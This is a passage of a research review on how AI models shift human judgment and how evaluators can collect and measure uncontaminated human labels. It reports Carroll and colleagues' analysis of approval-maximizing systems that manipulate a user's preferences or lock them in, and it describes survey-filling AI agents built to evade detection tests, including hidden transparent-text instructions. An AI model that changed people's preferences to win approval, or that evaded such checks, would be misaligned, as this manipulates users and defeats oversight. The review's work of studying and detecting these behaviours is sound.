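All these tests try to tell good changes from bad ones after they have happened. Carroll and colleagues start from the system's side and ask whose judgment it should satisfy when its own actions can change that judgment. The usual theory gives a person one fixed reward function, which assigns a value to each action. They let it depend on θ, the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system then maximizes

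*U* = Σ *R*_θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁),

where *s*ₜ is the situation at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the system's action, and the sum runs over all steps. To use the formula, the designer must decide which θ counts.

In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially values each showing at −100. The first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each showing at +100. Leaving him alone counts as 0.

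| Whose judgment counts | Value of showing Bob conspiracy theories three times |
|---|---|
| Bob before any influence | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob at the time of each showing | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

A system that maximizes Bob's approval at each moment will convert him despite the initial loss if it has at least three steps. One that maximizes his final approval will convert him even if it has only one step. Neither system needs to intend to manipulate him, because training favors whatever earns approval, and changing a person's preferences can be easier than satisfying them.

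Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a change that cannot be undone. If the long-run average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, a system that maximizes approval at each moment over a long enough period will always make the change. Having the system consider only the immediate future does not solve the problem, since clickbait, for example, wins approval immediately and does its damage later. They also liken ordinary training on human preferences to maximizing final approval, because raters choose between answers after reading them, so an answer can win by persuading the rater that it is good.

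Satisfying only the earlier self can also prevent changes for the better. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one and pull him back if he begins to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned what a patient valued at the first session could keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

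If old human judgments were the only standard, models could be marked wrong for reflecting what society has learned since. Raters in the 1950s might have accepted job advertisements addressed only to men, and a model that flagged them as unfair would have scored badly. In medicine, a model that reported a newly discovered side effect would lose points wherever the old labels ignored it. If developers trained models to agree with such labels, and people relied on the models, moral and scientific progress could slow. This is a strong objection to treating old labels as correct, but they can still be used to detect that judgments have changed, as long as disagreement with them does not automatically count as an error.

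Another option is to use the preferences a person would have developed without the system, which is close to the unexposed baseline in the argument about circular agreement. Comparing the person's current preferences with these shows how much influence a model has had. But treating them as the goal would mean giving up every improvement that comes from AI. Go professionals, for example, would have had to keep their old corner patterns.

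Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule, under which a system may influence someone only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every version of that person. The Go programs would probably pass, because players wanted to win both before and after training with them and changed only their opinion of which moves win games. A physician who learns about a drug interaction likewise wanted to protect patients all along. With Bob, the only policy that passes is to leave him alone, because his two selves want opposite things. A rater whose idea of a good essay has changed may be in a similar position, with no constant aim by which to judge the change. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals for a system, including this rule, and found that each either permits influence people may not want or forbids too much.

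## Collecting human answers that no model has shaped

To measure how far models have shifted people's judgments, an evaluator needs a baseline that models have not affected. This can mean answers written without a model's help, or answers from people whose judgment no model has ever influenced.

An evaluator can still get unaided answers by controlling how people work, but people whom no AI model has influenced are becoming rare. Even a rater who works alone with pen and paper may be influenced by earlier chatbot use. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) call this "residual spillover" in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*. They also expect some people to do the opposite and avoid phrases that sound like a chatbot.

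### Crowdworkers who use a model without saying so

The first estimates of covert chatbot use date from mid-2023. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) collected 46 summaries of medical abstracts from 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from summaries people had written for an earlier study. It classified 33% to 46% of the new summaries as model-written, depending on the confidence threshold. The sample was small, and the researchers chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

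Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) ran a larger follow-up that July on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, and reported it in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. They estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a model for the same kind of summary. They then randomly assigned 720 workers to different versions of the task. Without restrictions, an estimated 28% used a model. Directly asking workers not to use one and showing the abstract as an image, so that nobody could copy its text, together reduced this to 16%. Simply asking workers to use their own words had no clear effect.

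Efforts to prevent model use had side effects. Even among summaries that the classifier counted as human, those by workers who had received the direct request contained fewer of the abstract's essential keywords. Blocking copy and paste also removes a useful clue, because pasted text is one sign of chatbot use. Asking workers afterward whether they used a model is unreliable. Other evidence, such as an impossibly fast finish, showed that 31 workers had used one, but only 11 of them admitted it.

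Such rates can affect a gold label even when most raters work honestly. Suppose three people label each item and the majority decides. If 28% of raters independently use a model, at least two of the three will have used one on 19% of items. If 16% do, the figure is 7%.

### AI agents in online surveys

By 2025, a model could complete a questionnaire on its own. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent on OpenAI's o4-mini and gave it an invented person's age, education, income and home state. The agent kept a record of its earlier answers, moved the mouse as a person would and typed with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, the questions researchers include to catch careless respondents. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of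 pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of such evidence, concludes that researchers can no longer take careful, coherent answers as a sign of good data.

Westwood's experiment shows what is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that it blurs the differences between people who get help from a model, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that keep an account on a survey panel with no human involvement. The third is much harder because the better platforms verify identities and monitor accounts over time. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company.

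The most careful measurement so far is by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on several kinds of AI agent and on 211 people whom they surveyed in person. Five tests separated the two well:

- a check for typing that is too fast or too even
- questions that a model can answer but most people cannot
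- two hidden instructions in transparent text, which an agent reads and a person does not see
- reCAPTCHA, a background check for automated browsing

The researchers then ran the survey on seven platforms.

| Source of respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
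| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The samples were small, with 76 to 205 respondents per platform, and Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from the in-person rate. Some respondents who failed were probably real people who had pasted or looked up an answer.

Suspect responses changed a result on MTurk. Respondents there rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical than people surveyed in person did, averaging 2.33 compared with 0.86. After the researchers removed the responses that had failed a test, the averages were 1.22 and 0.85, and the difference was no longer significant. An evaluator using the raw data would have recorded the opinions of AI agents as human ones.

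A Prolific-funded study found less contamination than Zhang, Walatka and colleagues did. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. The detector had made no errors on 125 surveys completed by chatbots and 124 completed by people, but Westwood objects that outside researchers cannot examine it. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, which may explain part of the difference in results. Both studies found far more suspect responses on MTurk than anywhere else, and MTurk has since stopped accepting new customers.

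Tests for detecting AI agents in surveys work best when the agents' designers do not know the tests. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues had independent experts build six agents without this knowledge, and the tests detected all of them. A seventh designer, who knew every test and could practice on the survey, built an agent that passed all four tests the designer tried to beat. That agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so this kind of fraud is not yet profitable.

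People who write their own answers with a model's help are harder to detect, and the researchers acknowledge that their tests may miss them. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI on open-ended questions.

### Scoring labels without knowing the right answers

Detectors that look for a chatbot's style are of little use with labels, because clicking a button to mark a comment as toxic leaves no style to analyze. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding copied labels in data that has already been collected.

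Their method extends peer prediction, which scores people by how well their answers fit other people's when nobody knows the correct ones. Simple agreement cannot do this job, because two workers who copy the same model will agree perfectly. The new method therefore rewards agreement only beyond what a model's own answers predict. For yes/no labels, it works like this:

1. The evaluator has a model label the items.
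2. She groups the items by the model's label, for example putting all the comments it called toxic together.
3. Within a group, she compares one worker's label on a comment with a second worker's label on the same comment. A match earns the first worker a point.
4. She compares the first worker's label with the second worker's label on a different comment from that group. A match here costs a point.
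5. She repeats this for many comments and pairs of workers, then averages the results.

If *k* is the model's label and P(*k*) the share of items that received it, a worker's expected score is

Σₖ P(*k*) × [P(match on the same item | *k*) − P(match on different items | *k*)].

Suppose a model labels 100 comments toxic, but only 60 of them are. Two careful workers each label 90% of the comments correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the comments. Each labels 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the comments toxic, so one worker's label on one comment matches the other's label on a different comment 0.58² + 0.42² = 51% of the time. A worker who copies the model labels all 100 comments toxic.

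| Pair of workers | Match on the same comment | Match on different comments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful workers | 82% | 51% | 0.31 |
| A careful worker and a copier | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Simple agreement would rate the two copiers above the careful workers. Here the copiers get nothing, because their labels match as often on different comments as on the same comment. Workers who guess or always give the most common label also get nothing, for the same reason.

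The method protects against workers who copy or guess on some items and answer honestly on the rest, as long as, within each group, two people's honest answers are more closely related to each other than a model's answers are to a person's or to those of another copy of the model. Zhang, Pang and colleagues checked this condition on labels for offensive comments and on preferences between chatbot answers. It generally held when the evaluator used the same model as the copiers. An evaluator who doesn't know which model the copiers used can score the workers with several models and keep the lowest result.

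Protecting against every possible way of cheating would require a stronger condition, which failed in the researchers' tests because separate answers from one model remained related even within the groups. They set aside workers who blend their own judgment with the model's, calling this strategy unrealistic. But people who consider a suggestion and partly accept it do something similar without meaning to cheat, as the crowdworkers who saw GPT-4's tags probably did. The method therefore offers no guarantee against the most ordinary kind of AI-assisted label.

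The researchers tested detection by replacing some of the workers in real datasets with simulated cheaters, including some who copied GPT-4. They measured how often a randomly chosen real worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, which would happen half the time by chance. For preferences between chatbot answers, the real worker scored higher 85% of the time with the new score and 70% with the best of four older methods. For toxicity, the figures were 91% and 89%. The older methods also do well when few workers copy or when each copies a different model. If a model is much better than people at the task, the remaining agreement among people may consist of shared mistakes, which the method would reward.

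The score is also a risky way to choose raters for an agreement metric. A careful worker who honestly agrees with the model about nearly everything scores low, because their answers add little to the model's. Dropping low scorers would therefore lower the measured agreement even if nobody had copied. Using the score to estimate how contaminated a batch of labels is would be safer.

### Controlling the conditions

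Recording people's answers before they see any model output prevents anchoring. It takes longer if people then review the model's answers, and it relies on people grading well without support, which is disputed. The evaluator should collect all the answers before revealing any of the model's, because people who see the model's answer after each item can learn from it as they go, as in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces.

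None of this stops someone from opening a chatbot in another window. To prevent that, the evaluator has to watch people work, in person or on a video call in which they answer aloud. Rilla and colleagues consider live supervision the most reliable safeguard, but it takes much more staff time, and recording people raises privacy concerns. People who can come to a particular office are also a narrower group than an online panel, and supervision doesn't reduce carry-over.

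The staff time is manageable for a test set. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, unaided crowdworkers took 54 seconds per quote. At that speed, three people could each label 400 items in a combined 18 hours of supervised work. Supervising the hundreds of thousands of labels a developer might want for training would take far more staff time.

Projects that don't supervise participants can use cheaper obstacles to chatbot use, such as giving instructions in a video or blocking pasting. In a pilot study by Rilla and colleagues, 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, though some may not have been using a chatbot. Participants can get around each obstacle, since many models can now read a screenshot. Frequent warnings about AI may make participants suspect that a model is involved in the study and answer differently.

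### Labels from before ChatGPT

Human labels from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 avoid both covert chatbot use and the lingering influence of earlier chatbot use. They also cost little, because someone has already paid for them. Both teams that measured covert use among crowdworkers in 2023 used older summaries to train their classifiers. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* used answers from three pre-ChatGPT studies as its human standard and found that model-written answers were more alike and more positive, particularly about social groups.

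The main weakness of old labels is that public ones may have leaked into the model's training data. Suppose a model would match 70% of a set of old labels by its own judgment but has memorized a fifth of them. Its score will be 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 76%.

This can hide drift. If raters have moved six points toward the model, so that it also scores 76% on new labels, the evaluator will see no difference between the old and new scores and may conclude that human judgment has not changed. Unpublished labels from company or laboratory archives are safer for this comparison.

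Old labels also cover only old material, and some reflect facts or standards that have since changed.

### Recording AI use and recruiting non-users

An evaluator who needs new labels can record raters' AI use instead of trying to exclude it. Members of a standing panel could log which models they use, how often and for which tasks. The evaluator could then compare the labels of heavy and light users, and follow individual raters as their AI use changes.

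Such a panel is expensive to maintain, and its records of model use may be poor. In 2023, most of the workers who had clearly used a model did not admit it. Automatic logging would be more accurate, but people who value their privacy would refuse it. Heavy users also chose to use models heavily, so their judgments may have differed from other people's before they started. Randomly assigning access to a model would solve this problem, but only for influence after the assignment.

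Recruiting people who rarely use AI limits direct carry-over, but these people differ from users in other ways. In the July 2023 experiment, the estimated probability that a worker had used a model fell by 0.18 percentage points with each year of age, or about seven points over 40 years. Attitudes toward AI probably differ too, and these affected how people labeled in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

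Suppose frequent users agree with a model on 72% of items and non-users on 64%. If the non-users are older, and older people judged such items differently before chatbots existed, age may explain some or all of the eight-point gap. Weighting the groups to match in age would correct for that, but not for differences that nobody recorded. Models can also influence non-users indirectly.

### Developers who will not work without AI

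Some people no longer want to work without AI, even when they are paid to. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, encountered this while measuring whether AI tools make programmers faster. In its first study, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In August 2025, METR began a second study with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

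More developers than before declined to take part in METR's study because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they feared having to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed, but it attributes the refusals mainly to rising expectations of AI.

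The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less. METR believes the true gain is probably larger, because the missing people and tasks are those that AI helps most, but it regards the data as very weak evidence of the gain's size.

The study measured speed rather than judgment, but the same selection could distort human reference data. People who agree to label without AI are likely to be those who depend on it least. If they can also choose their items, they may skip those on which they would normally consult a model, where its influence is probably greatest. Both kinds of selection would make drift look smaller than it is.

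METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and a return to fixed tasks. Evaluators normally decide which items people label, so they can easily keep participants from selecting their own tasks. Finding a representative group of people who will work unaided is harder, and higher pay may be the most direct remedy.

### Sealing today's answers

If exposure to AI outputs keeps growing, people recruited today will have had less of it than people recruited in five years. An evaluator can therefore collect answers now, under supervision, and keep them unpublished so that developers cannot train on them. The evaluator can later have people judge the same items again and compare the two sets of answers.

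An evaluator who keeps a dataset secret pays for it years before benefiting from it, and outsiders cannot check it for mistakes. The evaluator can at least publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, so that anyone can verify later that the file is unchanged. Testing a model on a company's servers reveals the items to that company, though not the labels, so it makes sense to split the data and open the parts at different times.

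Sealed answers cannot show what people thought before 2022. Raters in late 2026 have been exposed to chatbots for four years, so their answers can serve only as a baseline for measuring further drift.

### What readers highlight for their own reasons

Shared guidelines can also make crowdworkers agree more than people who follow none. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, avoided this by using as their human standard judgments that people had made without being asked. Both work at Glasp, and one operates the platform that supplied the data, so they have a commercial interest in showing that such data are useful.

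Readers on the platform highlight passages of web pages to remember or quote them, and they do so without pay or instructions. The study used 2,523 sets of these highlights on 120 documents. It had 18 models from 11 companies rank every sentence in each document by importance and kept the top fifth of each ranking, then cut the readers' sets to the same size for comparison.

Raw overlap would be misleading, because two readers who both tend to mark early, short sentences will share some choices by position and length alone. The researchers therefore calculated the overlap expected if each choice were replaced with a random sentence of similar position and length. They subtracted this from the actual overlap, divided by the number of sentences chosen, and called the result excess agreement. In a typical document, each side chose 14 of 70 sentences.

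| | Sentences shared | Expected from position and length | Excess agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.040 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 0.203 |

These two models agreed with each other more than most pairs did, but the median across all 153 pairs of models was still 0.093, more than twice the agreement between readers. The smallest models agreed with one another about as much as readers did. Agreement between models and readers ranged from 0.006 to 0.047, and no model agreed with readers detectably more than readers agreed with one another.

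The size of the gap depends on how the choices are trimmed. The researchers used the models' top choices but trimmed readers' longer sets at random, because readers do not rank their highlights. When they trimmed the models' choices at random too, excess agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell to 0.122, about three times the readers' figure.

The models also shared a task, while the readers weren't given one. When a model's goal changed from ranking sentences by importance to predicting what a reader would mark, its agreement with its own earlier choices fell to 39% of the usual level. Rewording the instruction without changing the goal kept agreement at 91% of that level. Some of the gap between models and readers may therefore reflect the readers' different purposes.

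Highlights have a practical advantage as human reference data because someone who marks a passage for her own use has little reason to let a chatbot do it. But readers made these highlights over about seven years, so some had probably used chatbots by then, and the released data do not show when each reader made them. The researchers also had to assume that readers chose their highlights independently. The platform hides other people's highlights by default, and its operator says few readers change this setting, but the researchers could not verify that claim. A highlight also shows only that someone wanted to keep a passage, so it cannot replace a rating of whether an answer is correct or safe.

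### Reporting how people gave their answers

Evaluators can choose between these sources of data only if dataset reports describe how people worked, and many do not. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed reports on 101 benchmarks for models that process both images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, meaning people's results on the same test. Of those 49, one stated a time limit for its annotators and one stated the screen resolution.

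Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims that a model outperforms people. They base their recommendations on a review of measurement theory and provide a checklist for reporting a baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, requires evaluators to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It also requires them to report any differences between the test given to people and the one given to the model.

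For measuring drift, the most important of these details is which resources raters had, because this should show whether they could consult a model. Evaluators should also record the date of each answer, how often each rater had already used models for that kind of judgment, and what prevented raters from using one during the session.

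## Measuring how far human judgment has moved

An evaluator who has no human answers free of model influence can still estimate how far judgments have moved since an earlier date. The simplest tool is a repeated control item, which people judge again later in unchanged form. If their ratings differ, either their standards have moved or they were never very consistent, and it takes many ratings to tell which.

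### The same research idea, rated twice

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, by Zhang, Wang and Chen, used a repeated item to check whether an AI system had improved. In each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, 63 researchers at Duke University rated seven research ideas. Six came from the AI system. The seventh came from a published paper close to the participant's field and was the same in both rounds, though participants did not know it would return. They scored each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and rated it overall from 0 to 10, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

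The system had generated 100 ideas for each participant, and a language model had picked the best six. After the first round, the team tuned this model to the human ratings and had it pick six from the same 100 again. On average, nearly three of the six were the same as before.

| | Change in overall rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated human-written idea | +0.44 | −0.12 to 1.01 |
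| AI ideas, uncorrected | +0.29 | |
| AI ideas, after subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea | −0.16 | −0.77 to 0.45 |

Without the repeated idea, the team might have reported the 0.29 points as a gain from tuning, but the gain vanished after the correction. Similarly, when the team left out AI ideas that appeared in both rounds, a gain of 0.57 points shrank to 0.12.

But the rise in the repeated idea's rating was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12), although some ways of removing outliers made it significant. The experiment shows that the uncorrected gain was poor evidence of improvement, but tuning may still have helped as much as it first seemed to, because the interval for the corrected gain includes 0.29.

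Individual ratings were too noisy to show whether opinions had changed. Test-retest reliability, which would be 1 if everyone had repeated their first rating exactly, was 0.59. A person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points for anyone to be confident that it reflected a change of opinion.

Repeating more items makes the estimate of change more precise. A separate group of 24 people rated all seven ideas again in the second round, and their ratings rose by 0.13 points (confidence interval from −0.24 to 0.51). This interval is a third narrower than the one from 63 people, because each person supplied seven comparisons. However, repeating more items requires a longer survey or fewer new items.

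The study does not establish that AI caused the change, since everyone rated AI ideas in both rounds and there was no unexposed group for comparison. Zhang, Wang and Chen suggest that participants may have become familiar with the rating form, compared the human idea with the AI ones, or changed their views through reading.

Higher ratings also don't necessarily mean that people's judgments have moved toward a model's. To test for that, an evaluator has to record the model's rating of the control item at the start and check whether people's ratings approach it. It also helps to check which qualities drive the overall rating. In this study, their relative importance did not change detectably. If raters began to weigh clarity and originality as a particular model does, that would be more specific evidence of the model's influence than a general rise in scores.

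### How the choice of repeated items can mislead

Testing organizations face the same problem when they reuse an essay question and need to know whether this year's raters are as strict as last year's. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes the usual solution, trend scoring, in which the new raters rescore a selection of old answers. It also shows that the selection alone can make the raters appear to have drifted.

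Suppose scores are either 1 or 2, and new raters give half of the answers a 1 and the other half a 2, whatever the old score was. The table follows one of their examples, with 100 answers in each selection.

| Old answers selected | Old average | New average | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with a 1, 50 with a 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |
| 10 with a 1, 90 with a 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | Raters became stricter |
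| 80 with a 1, 20 with a 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Raters became more lenient |

The new raters behave identically in all three cases. To avoid the error, Donoghue and Sgammato use second scores that other raters gave at the time of the original scoring. They group the answers by first score, so that all the answers that first received a 2 are together, and compare the new raters' scores with the old second scores within each group. If the two are similar, standards have not moved. In their simulations, this method was effective, unlike the usual comparison.

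The same mistake can distort an agreement metric. Agreement can only fall if an evaluator repeats only items on which people first agreed with a model, and can only rise if she repeats only the disagreements. She should therefore choose the repeated items at random and have at least two people label each one in the first round.

Testing programs can then correct for a shift. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes adjusting the later scores by the average difference between the two groups of raters. This makes scores from different years comparable without anyone having to decide which group had the better standard.

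### Running the frozen-model check

Researchers can also detect a change in human judgment by comparing people's scores with those of a program that stays the same. Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer (2014), in *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score*, tested this idea on essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. They compared human scores with those of e-rater, an automated essay scorer, and concluded that monitoring the gap over time helps keep the meaning of the scores consistent.

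The frozen-model check applies the same idea to agreement. An evaluator who is starting now could run it as follows:

1. Collect a large pool of items of one kind and divide it at random into batches, one for each planned round.
2. Run the model on every batch immediately and store its outputs, so that the check still works if the developer later retires the model.
3. Have people label one batch now, and keep the others unpublished.
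4. In each later round, give a new batch to comparable annotators, with the same instructions, labeling page and pay.
5. Compare each round's labels with the stored outputs, and record how often people used each label and how often they agreed with one another.

Annotators can't remember earlier answers, because every batch is new to them. The batches also differ only by chance, because the division is random. If an evaluator instead gathers new items every year, agreement may rise just because the later items are easier.

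Changes in people or procedures can also look like drift toward the model:

| What changed | How it could raise agreement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Newer items have more obvious answers | Draw all batches from one pool |
| Guidelines | New wording happens to match the model's standard | Give the old guidelines to a random half of the annotators |
| Annotators | Replacements are more skilled or use AI more | Report returning and new annotators separately |
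| Practice or fatigue | People become more careful, or fall back on the most common label | Hide repeated items early and late in the task |

Judgments can change considerably even if the annotators and the task stay the same. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in eight batches. The paper's version of kappa fell by more than 0.32 over the project. Two of the three gave long runs of the same label, as if they were not paying attention. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that the annotators labeled within a minute of each other, but 0.65 on those they labeled more than a day apart.

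Hidden repeats can miss this kind of change if there are too few of them. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether contrasting phrases in research papers were annoying. On 80 repeated items, one kept 61 labels and the other kept 67, and few of the changes involved the label "annoying". But one annotator used that label for 5.6% of items from recent papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. Because the items appeared in random order, such a shift should affect all kinds of papers about equally, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the overall rate.

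Similarity scores can also mislead when text length changes. Liu (2026), in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, withdraws an earlier finding that conservative Reddit users began writing more alike after ChatGPT's release. The first version used a similarity score that rose with comment length. The comments' average length had fallen from about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then leveled off, which made it look as if a trend toward more varied writing had suddenly ended. When Liu compared only comments of similar length, the jump in similarity shrank from 0.96 to 0.13 SD and was no longer statistically significant.

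Liu also tested all the other dates from April 2019 to October 2025 as possible turning points, and more than a third showed a larger rise than the date of ChatGPT's release. An evaluator with labels from many dates can run the same test before attributing a change to a particular model.

### Designs that can identify AI as the cause

Repeated items and frozen models show that judgments have moved, but not why. Finding the cause requires comparing people whose exposure to AI differs for reasons unrelated to their judgment.

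Random assignment is the most reliable way to get a comparison group. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) randomly chose which students could use AI in a first session, then had everyone write an essay without it in a second. An evaluator could do the same with annotators. Everyone would label a batch unaided, a random half would work with a model for some weeks, and everyone would then label new items unaided. If the assisted half's agreement with the frozen model rose more, the assistance caused the difference.

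To test whether the effect builds up, the experiment also needs to vary the amount of exposure. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a study of AI companionship, had 2,028 UK adults talk with a model every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had one conversation and returned a month later. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment with a longer follow-up, which gave some scientists AI feedback on their drafts and then checked their papers for AI-written text over the next year. Both designs would work for measuring changes in labels, though neither study did this.

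Most potential annotators already use chatbots, so an experiment may have to take AI away from them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or for one day, using software that blocked more than thirty assistants. The one-day group was the control. Because it also had to give up AI, dropout rates were less likely to differ between the groups.

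The 14-day group became slightly less lonely, by 0.10 SD relative to the control group. Zhao and colleagues did not measure the kind of judgments evaluators collect. If they had, a move away from the models' answers during the break would have been evidence of earlier carry-over. But only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part. At the follow-up two weeks later, 76% of the 14-day group responded, compared with 66% of the control group, and unequal dropout can undo some of the benefit of random assignment.

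#### Models with opposed views

Randomly assigning people to models that disagree can help to tell learning from drift, and it can also show that a model caused a change. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For each topic, they randomly assigned participants to a three-minute conversation with a conservative-leaning, liberal-leaning or balanced model, or to no conversation. Some of the leaning models were instructed to argue their side, and others only to stay on topic.

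Comparing the two leaning groups cancels out anything that happens in every conversation, such as thinking about the proposal for longer. When the models were instructed to argue, people moved toward the side they heard. Without those instructions, the difference between the groups was −0.2 percentage points, and the confidence interval excluded the smallest effect that Aldahoul and colleagues had decided in advance would matter. This is good evidence that a short, ordinary conversation about policy has little effect on average, though it does not cover months of use.

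Every model in the paper leaned Democratic when it answered survey questions as a US voter. To detect an influence that the models share, the experiment also needs people who use neither model. Aldahoul and colleagues compared both groups with people who had the balanced conversation or no conversation, and found no detectable difference when the models were not instructed to argue.

#### Delayed access, bans and outages

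Companies sometimes create a comparison group by releasing a product in one place before another. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) studied the petition site Change.org. In late 2023, the site fully launched an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada 11 weeks before it reached Australia.

The researchers measured how much petitions changed in the three countries and subtracted the change in Australia over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. Access to the tool raised the average similarity between petitions by 0.056, or 23% of its earlier level. The method assumes that the countries would have followed parallel trends without the tool. Their trends were parallel before the launch, and adding New Zealand and India to the comparison gave consistent results.

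Corpus and colleagues estimate that the tool wrote over half of the petitions by people who had access to it, so the result describes text written with the tool's help. Measuring carry-over would have required asking people in both regions, before Australia received the tool, to write or judge something without it. An evaluator who learns of a staggered release in advance could arrange that.

Bans take access away from people who already have it. When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) used the same ban to study how access affects programmers' code, skills and exchange of knowledge. The quick recovery suggests that bans have a weakness as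 experiments, since people may get around them or switch to another tool.

A short ban or outage is also a poor test of carry-over, because people retain what they have learned from a model while it is unavailable. Such an interruption is more useful for detecting covert help. If annotators who are supposed to work unaided agree with a chatbot less while it is down, some of them were probably using it.

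#### Why heavy and light users are a weak comparison

Comparing the labels of heavy and light AI users would be much easier, but the two groups may have differed from the start. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research in which students who enjoyed writing tended to add their own thinking to AI text, while those who struggled were more likely to adopt it whole.

Heavy users could agree with a model more than light users do even if it had changed nobody's mind, because people who already share its taste will find its answers better and use it more. Following the same people over time controls for fixed differences between them, but not for changes, such as a new job, that alter both their use of AI and their standards.

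Random assignment no longer protects a comparison from bias if researchers regroup the participants by what they did afterward. Velez and colleagues did this when they singled out people with recent openings for basic income. Corpus and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing everyone who had access to the tool with everyone who didn't, whether or not those with access used it.

### How many people an experiment needs

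The necessary size depends mainly on how small an effect the experiment has to detect. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real and as large as they assume, the result will be statistically significant in 80% of such experiments. For two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold, the number of people in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²,

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because *d* is squared, an effect a tenth as large requires a hundred times as many people.

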